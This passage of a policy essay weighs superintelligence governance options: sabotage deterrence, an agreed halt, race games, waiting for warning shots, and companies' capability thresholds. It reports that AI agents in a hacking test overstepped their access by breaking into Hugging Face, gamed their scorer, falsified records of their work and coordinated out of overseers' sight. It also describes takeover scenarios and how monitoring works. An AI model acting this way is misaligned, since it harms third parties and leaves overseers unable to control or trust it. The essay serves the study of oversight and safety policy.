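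The attacks would escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Hackers or insiders could then quietly corrupt a training run so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then strike the data centre with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The authors think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could escape attack by moving its data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

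They argue that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, but that governments need to stabilise it. They say each side should explain which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and avoid fortifying them. States could also demand inspections, to avoid bombing sites that only run consumer services. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says the arrangement should last for some years, until states can move to one with better verification.

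*Superintelligence Strategy* shares much of MIRI's pessimism about control. It calls losing control "highly likely and the default" if anyone starts recursive self-improvement at full speed with today's safeguards. It rejects a voluntary moratorium on the grounds that states would be unlikely to keep it. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and rivals would suspect each other of continuing in secret. The paper and MIRI expect much the same disaster, but the paper proposes sabotage rather than a halt because they differ on enforcement.

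### An agreed halt, and MIRI's comparison

A state that fears domination can also support a halt, because it would give up its own chance of ruling the world in return for denying that chance to its rivals. MIRI would start with an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to monitor AI development and shut it down. Governments could build this before agreeing that a halt is necessary. The draft treaty in the previous section shows what a halt might look like.

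*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four trajectories, including the present one, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone. MIRI used its own judgement to rate how much of each risk a trajectory carries.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as a lasting dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
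| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Someone who thinks alignment is easy would lower the first rating for the national project, but its ratings for war and dictatorship would stay high. The low rating for war under a halt depends on states joining willingly, because the draft treaty allows members to bomb data centres outside the coalition.

MIRI also expects mutual sabotage to end up resembling a halt. Sabotage works only if each state can see a rival's progress and stop it before the rival gets too far ahead. States might have to allow inspections or dismantle data centres to make that possible, and the result would look much like an Off Switch.

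### The same belief in a two-state game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the race to a simple game. Two countries each choose to develop AGI at a baseline pace, or to accelerate and pay less attention to risk. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers dangers such as losing control. A country that stays at the baseline pace while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if:

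(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 30. If c is 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual caution. If c is 40, neither country gains by abandoning mutual caution, but mutual acceleration is also stable, so they have to find a way to slow down together. Expecting the leader to dominate makes A − B large and favours racing, while fear of losing control raises c.

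This game leaves out sabotage and secret cheating, but a small extension can add both. Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate its rival, provided it keeps control of its AI. As an illustration, say each state values dominating at 100, a secure balance of power at 60, and being dominated at 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −100.

In an open race, each state has an even chance of coming first. A state that breaks an agreement without being noticed always comes first. A rival that notices can join the race on equal terms or sabotage the cheater's project. Sabotage leaves the cheater with a payoff of 20 and the saboteur with 45, because sabotage may bring retaliation.

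Take a 5% chance that the winner loses control. An open race is then worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5 to each state, and undetected cheating is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90. Keeping the agreement is worth 60. The best policy now depends on how likely cheating is to go undetected:

- **30%:** Cheating is worth 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 42.5 = 56.75. That is less than 60, so the agreement holds without a threat of force.
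- **50%:** If the rival would respond only by racing, cheating is worth 66.25 and the agreement fails. If the rival would respond with sabotage, cheating is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55, and the agreement holds.
- **70%:** Cheating is worth 69 even under the threat of sabotage. Each state expects the other to cheat, so both race.

The next table shows results for different chances of losing control. The last two columns give the highest chance of undetected cheating at which an agreement still holds.

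| Chance that the winner loses control | Value of an open race | Agreement alone | Agreement backed by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 42.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 10% | 35 | 56% | 67% |
| 20% | 20 | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the threat of sabotage has no effect because the rival has no reason to believe it. A state that is certain of controlling its AI would rather join the race (worth 50) than strike (worth 45). When the risk of losing control is 20%, even perfectly hidden cheating is worth no more than the balance of power, so the agreement needs no enforcement. Other numbers would change these thresholds, but a greater risk of losing control would still make restraint easier.

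The states also have to agree about the danger. Suppose two governments are equally sure that the leader will dominate, and cheating has a 60% chance of going undetected. A government that sees a 20% chance of losing control will keep the agreement, but one that sees none will break it, even under the threat of sabotage. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that cooperation requires a shared assessment of the risks and a way to verify promises.

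### Objections to deterrence, and the replies

Critics have focused on whether sabotage could work as *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. David Abecassis, giving a personal view in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, starts with the red line, the action that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks proposes setting it at fully automated AI research. Abecassis replies that this leaves very little time to respond. He adds that AI takes over research gradually, so a rival could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

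Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years. They add that vague lines can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that line is, but no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas governments could argue for months about whether a company had fully automated its research.

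Rivals may also fail to detect each other's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage it needlessly, or might miss a new model design and respond too late. China, in turn, would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, some at several sites. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may learn to spread training across many smaller facilities.

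Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings, and that most laboratories have lax security. They also say poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their reply is strongest while training remains concentrated. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, as MIRI expects, small hidden clusters will be as much a problem for sabotage as for a treaty. Inspections would help, but Abecassis considers the argument circular because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

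Even a well-aimed attack might only delay a project, and delay is a weak deterrent if the prize is world domination. Developers can restore a saved copy of a damaged model, and Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects while both continued to advance, which the simple game above leaves out. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is useful even against a determined rival, because it forces the rival to spend money on defence and reveals its intentions. This claim is more modest than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which says a state seeking a monopoly must expect rivals to disable its project before it nears completion.

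The most serious objection to deterrence is that it could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of attacking an American data centre. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that MAIM depends on a constant readiness to attack first, whereas nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate.

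Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect states to consider preventive attacks whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and think clear warnings would make those attacks less likely. This fairly answers critics who blame MAIM for dangers any race would create. It answers Mazarr less well, because a government that prepares openly for a first strike gives its rival a reason to hide or strike sooner.

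The critics propose different responses to these problems. Abecassis wants earlier red lines around chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which inspectors could monitor more easily. That would turn deterrence into a near-halt in AI development and delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

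### Whether a lead would last

If rivals can catch up quickly, both a national project and sabotage of a rival's project risk war over a temporary lead. Preventing one country from dominating is then no longer a reason for a halt, but misalignment still is, since a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous even if several countries had one.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap between states will be large. They put China about six months behind the United States in 2025 and think it could probably steal an American model. Well-protected nuclear weapons would also preserve the ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once research is automated, a gap of a few months could become a huge difference in capability.

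Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries must be validated and factories built for new goods, so many gains would take years to reach the battlefield. This is a good argument against expecting a sudden monopoly on weapons, though it matters less if AI also speeds up testing and production. Mazarr accepts that leaders might still act rashly if they believed a decisive moment was near.

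History gives reason to doubt that the leader in AI will dominate. Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both faded as others copied the technology, according to an essay introducing RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The report, published in February 2026, examines when AGI might break this pattern. Its simulations produce two stable outcomes. In one, technology spreads and early leads shrink. In the other, feedback passes a critical level and even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance.

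Recursive self-improvement is only one source of such feedback. A leader can also learn from the data its deployed systems produce, or reinvest its profits in infrastructure that rivals cannot match. So a lead may last even if progress is gradual. The simulations concern economic power, which falls short of the world domination Bostrom describes. They suggest that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. This could encourage a worried government to compete harder, or to sabotage its rival, before it knows whether the lead will last.

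Other researchers at RAND want policies that do not depend on the answer. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, rather than the sprint for AGI that many national security experts imagine. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict it. A July 2026 RAND paper adds that a country that loses the sprint could still pull ahead later if it copes better with AI accidents and attacks. That is plausible if the winner gains only a temporary lead, but a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent any such recovery.

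## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and whether to wait for a warning

Treaties, races and threats of sabotage all require governments to act before anyone has built a superintelligence, and many officials want evidence of danger first. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. People had argued for years about whether a warning shot would come and whether it would change anything, and they can now compare some of their predictions with a real event.

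### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. OpenAI placed the agents in isolated virtual computers and intended most of them to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used weaker safeguards than in its public products to see what the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

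The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had discovered how to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week and divided the work among themselves. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

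The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on the test. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to reject any flag obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face thought they wanted the test's answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR's explanation has better support because its investigators had the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI's scorer never checked how flags were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

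Some of the behaviour resembled what people who fear a takeover had predicted. To help the group, agents ran experiments that could ruin their own scores. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. These were small trials, however, and the agents' reasoning showed that they meant to fool the scorer, not people.

The agents did limited damage. They reached five customer datasets, collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

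### Acting on evidence, or acting first

Preparatory governance builds monitoring, legal powers and agreed triggers, and uses them once evidence of danger appears. Preemptive governance restricts the technology before then.

A conditional pause is an example of the preparatory approach. Developers agree, or a law requires them, to stop making models more capable once a model fails a set danger test, for instance by showing that it could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. They may continue only after showing that they have dealt with the risk. Supporters prefer this to an immediate pause because safety researchers get to study stronger models, and because companies more readily accept a rule that does not restrict them yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because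 the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. Amodei compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria.

The trigger is the weak point of a plan that waits for a warning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block a joint response. Companies' published thresholds differ, and nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. The paper recommends that governments focus on their capacity to respond, which they can define without first agreeing on which risks are greatest. Truby, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, proposes a UN-backed framework of warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures. Such plans would need to exist well in advance if AI begins to automate its own development, because according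 to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), society would then have much less time to adapt.

People who favour preemption doubt that a useful warning will come. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to shut it down. Any warning would have to come from a weaker system, and the public might then respond to the wrong danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, governments might do nothing about superintelligence.

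Even a warning that people understand may not lead to adequate action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that no such event will produce an appropriate response. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, calls it a fantasy that a smaller disaster will bring the safety movement easy support.

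*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a winner-takes-all race. A disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so learning that it would be worse than they thought gives neither a reason to let the other go first. If each developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, a warning even speeds up the race. In the model, a severe enough warning can still help if it leads governments to impose liability or share out the winner's gains. Officials could draft such measures beforehand, and *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that preparation is valuable because the default response could be good or bad.

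### A small decision model

Four numbers capture most of this disagreement. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, w the chance that a usable warning comes first, and r the chance that people respond adequately and in time once it does. Count the catastrophe as a loss of 100, and let C be the cost of early action on the same scale. If early action removes the danger completely, it is better than waiting when:

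100 × p × (1 − w × r) > C

For example, if p = 10%, w = 60% and r = 50%, a warning prevents the catastrophe 30% of the time, and waiting has an expected loss of 7. Acting early is better if the loss from doing so is 5, but not if it is 8.

The next table shows how likely a successful warning (w × r) must be for waiting to be at least as good as acting early.

| Chance of catastrophe | Early action costs 1 | Early action costs 5 | Early action costs 20 |
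|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Waiting is always as good | Waiting is always better | Waiting is always better |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | Waiting is always better |
| 25% | 96% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 98% | 90% | 60% |

Whether to wait for a warning depends mostly on the chance of catastrophe and the cost of early action. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and the cost at 5% of the loss from a catastrophe should wait even if no warning will ever come. Someone who counts extinction as the loss of all future generations will put the relative cost of early action near zero, and should wait only if a successful warning is almost certain.

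For people between these extremes, whether to wait depends on the chance of a warning (w) multiplied by the chance of an adequate response to it (r). A likely warning is therefore not enough. With a 10% danger and a cost of 5, a 90% chance of a warning still doesn't justify waiting if the chance of an adequate response is only 50%.

Preparation is meant to raise r. Suppose it adds a loss of 1 and raises r from 50% to 80%, while the danger stays at 10%. If a warning is 90% likely, waiting with preparation has a total expected loss of 3.8, compared with 5 for early action. If a warning is 60% likely, the total is 6.2, so early action is better. At 20%, preparation adds more loss than it prevents.

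Early action can also fail. In the first illustration, if rivals evade a ban so that it only halves the danger, acting early means losing 5 to the ban itself and an expected 3.5 to the remaining danger, which is worse than waiting.

### What different parties concluded

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in the more dangerous kinds of training and testing. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This amounts to a conditional pause, but OpenAI chose most of the conditions after the event and decides for itself when it has met them.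 OpenAI has an interest in describing the failure as something better safeguards can fix, but delaying its largest training run was expensive, which suggests its concern was real.

Amodei used the incident to argue for pacing, in which companies would slow the growth of capabilities under outside supervision. He accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than those involved, might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason for pacing was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In an essay from before the incident, he had suggested that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far away.

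In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME that September, Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti (2026) had already asked for a ban in June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, so the incident cannot explain his position, though it gave him a new argument for it.

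Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, did report a change of mind. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) described the event as more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then gradually gain control of the company's research, and later of systems that governments depend on. The agents in this incident made little effort to hide from people, and later ones may hide better, so Cotra doubts that another warning this clear will come in time. In the model above, this doubt means a lower w after the first warning, which makes waiting for a second harder to defend.

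Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew almost the opposite lesson from the incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he thought it showed that no company working in secret could make AI safe, and that defenders everywhere needed broad access to AI. This view suits a company that distributes open models, though Hugging Face had also just defended itself against an attack by AI agents.

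California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

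The complaint, which does not rest on a takeover scenario, appears to assume that failures will be small enough and far enough apart for a court to correct the company's behaviour before a much worse one occurs. If that assumption is wrong, a penalty after the fact comes too late, though an order to change testing practices could still help.

### How good the response has been

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity brought down the shared software store, and the security staff who repaired it did not know what the other team had seen. They closed some gaps, and the tests resumed within days. OpenAI later found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. So the company could have detected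 the danger in time, but it had not applied its monitors to these tests or made sure reports reached the people in charge.

OpenAI's response after July was much stronger, but outsiders learned the facts slowly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI in the first days, when it gave no date for a full account. The two main reports appeared on August 26, five weeks after the company admitted its role. OpenAI set the scope of METR's work and could redact non-public information. METR also acknowledged that, when making judgement calls in drafting, it considered its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A reader responding to the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong argued that the law should compel companies to admit investigators after serious incidents, much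 as aviation authorities investigate crashes.

Politicians responded with proposals as well as the lawsuit. *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in Congress, explicitly citing the incident. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September, legislators in the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligence. The same month, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed those calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions.

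This response is more than the strongest pessimists about warning shots would have predicted, since a hack that injured nobody led to delayed training and new bills. But it is slow compared with the dangers Amodei and Cotra describe. California took almost four months to file its complaint, and a court may take far longer to decide it. If agents become much more dangerous within 6 to 12 months, the most useful measures are those that companies can take at once or officials can already impose.

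### Why the incident could confirm opposite views

Someone who expects an AI takeover sees agents that cooperated without permission, made sacrifices for the group and falsified records, while someone who expects AI to behave as an ordinary technology sees a company that tested hacking tools with weak safeguards, a victim that contained the attack, and a list of repairs. OpenAI found that its production setup can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This supports the second reading, provided that companies always use such protections and more capable agents do not learn to evade them.

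An event supports one theory over another only to the extent that it was more likely under that theory. Suppose someone gives the takeover view a 10% chance of being right, and thinks an incident like this was 80% likely if the view is right and 60% likely if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the incident raises the 10% to about 13%. If they had thought the incident only 5% likely if the view is wrong, the 10% would have risen to 64%. Sceptics who already expected careless testing and clever cheating therefore had little reason to change their minds.

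Earlier research suggests that stronger evidence might still not lead the two sides to agree. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which people who disagreed about AI risk looked for the evidence that would most change their views. The strongest candidate was an evaluator's finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate of doom from 0.1% to 1%. In the model above, a 1% estimate still favours waiting at all three costs.

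Answering some of the questions that METR's investigation left out would do more to help decide between the two views. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to find the cause of such behaviour and judge whether a developer's planned fixes would work. Tracing the behaviour to a single faulty test environment would favour the ordinary explanation, while finding similar behaviour across many training runs, even after the fixes, would favour the more alarming one.

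## Company safety frameworks built on capability thresholds

Several AI companies had written plans for responding to signs of danger long before the Hugging Face attack. METR proposed such plans in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with published policies. The plans tie a company's precautions to tests of its own models, so they work only if the tests reveal a danger before it causes harm.

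### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective step if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained the approach in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). He thought that the best models of the time could not yet cause a catastrophe, but that this might change quickly and unpredictably. He saw if-then commitments as a way to prepare without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

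The company first names a threat, such as a terrorist with little scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. It then names the capability that would enable the attack, such as the ability to guide a novice through an expert's work. Testers look for that capability, perhaps by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. Finally, the company commits to safeguards that depend on the result. It might promise to block requests for help with such weapons and protect the model from theft, and to delay release or stop training if those measures are not ready.

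Because safeguards take time to build, the company needs a warning level below the dangerous one. If it tests every three months and needs six months to install a safeguard, the warning level must be low enough that models cross it at least nine months before they become dangerous. If progress then unexpectedly doubles in speed, models will cover the same gap in capability in four and a half months. A model that crosses the warning level just after a test could go unnoticed for three months, leaving the company only six weeks to install the safeguard.

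### The threshold for automated research

People who expect a sudden takeover have the most reason to watch the threshold for automated AI research, because recursive self-improvement would begin there. Anthropic has rewritten its version several times. Its first policy, in 2023, set capability levels and the protections each one required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. A model would cross it by doing all the work of a junior remote researcher, or by speeding up progress so much that two years of average progress happened in one.

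The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. Its threshold has two parts, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). First, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, automated research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power, has to be a plausible cause of that pace.

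In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer included the promise to pause. The new version separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and provided for risk reports with outside review. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to binding itself in advance. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." This is a serious argument if the danger is an AI takeover, which would harm everyone whichever company caused it, but Anthropic also had a financial interest in dropping the promise, which was the most expensive in the policy.

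The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two capability levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. For self-improvement, High means a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. Critical means a superhuman research agent, or several months of progress so fast that each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

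Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.0, of September 2025, had one for AI that had already accelerated AI progress substantially, and another for AI that could replace, at about the same cost, any Google team working to improve AI. Version 3.1, of April 2026, keeps critical levels for AI research and groups them with misalignment. It also adds a level, which the company only tracks, for a model's ability to act unnoticed and recognise its own circumstances (stealth and situational awareness). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

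Arithmetic from Cotra helps to compare these thresholds. If more computing power and better algorithms each contribute half of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra also assumes that researchers' work and the computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms. If computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3² = 9 times as much work. The table extends the calculation to other speeds.

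| Overall progress | Improvement in algorithms | Research work needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 4 times as much |
| 2 times as fast (Anthropic's threshold) | 3 times as fast | 9 times as much |
| 5 times as fast (one of OpenAI's Critical signs) | 9 times as fast | 81 times as much |

Cotra estimates that AI must multiply researchers' work by four to nine to double the overall pace of progress, and perhaps by ten after some months, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The model is crude, but it suggests that a threshold based on overall speed is reached late. By the time Anthropic's threshold is met, AI has already multiplied its researchers' work several times over. A company that relied on OpenAI's measure of speed would wait much longer, though the framework's other sign,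 a superhuman research agent, might appear sooner.

### Measuring the acceleration in 2026

In its first risk report under the new policy, in February, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed, but largely because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It called the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

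Anthropic's estimates then moved towards the threshold. Its documentation for the Mythos model, which METR (2026) cited in July, put the overall speed-up "well short of" double. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic conceded in the private version that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

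Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing from it.

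METR had much better access for its next study, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees over 11 weeks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the benchmark analysis, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

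Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies but receives access and free use of their models. A companion study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although the catastrophic risk from them was low.

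Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This basis was legitimate because the policy counts expected progress. It also let Anthropic say it had met the threshold without endorsing METR's estimate for its existing models. Since the promise to pause was no longer in force, meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige the company to stop.

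Google DeepMind reported a different result in October. Although AI wrote most of its production code, its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily and it found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Then, in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two companies may be progressing differently or measuring different things. Outsiders can't use a threshold of "substantial" acceleration, as in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, to settle the matter, because it doesn't include a figure.

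### The assumptions in a sudden takeover

Capability thresholds suit a danger that comes from one identifiable model, which a developer can test before deciding whether to release it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries that an agent tested alone might never have made. A check before public release would also miss models that are only for internal use, such as "Model 2" in Anthropic's August report. METR (2026) argued in its June progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for addressing misalignment than assessments of one model at its release. Anthropic's risk reports are a step in that direction.

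Thresholds also work only if capabilities rise slowly enough for people to measure them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Even when capabilities change gradually, outside review takes time. The August report described models as of July 15, and METR published its review of the research section on November 5, about 16 weeks after that date. At twice the earlier pace of progress, those 16 weeks would bring as much progress as more than seven months did before. If a takeover could follow automated research within months, a review that took this long would mostly be a record of what had already happened.

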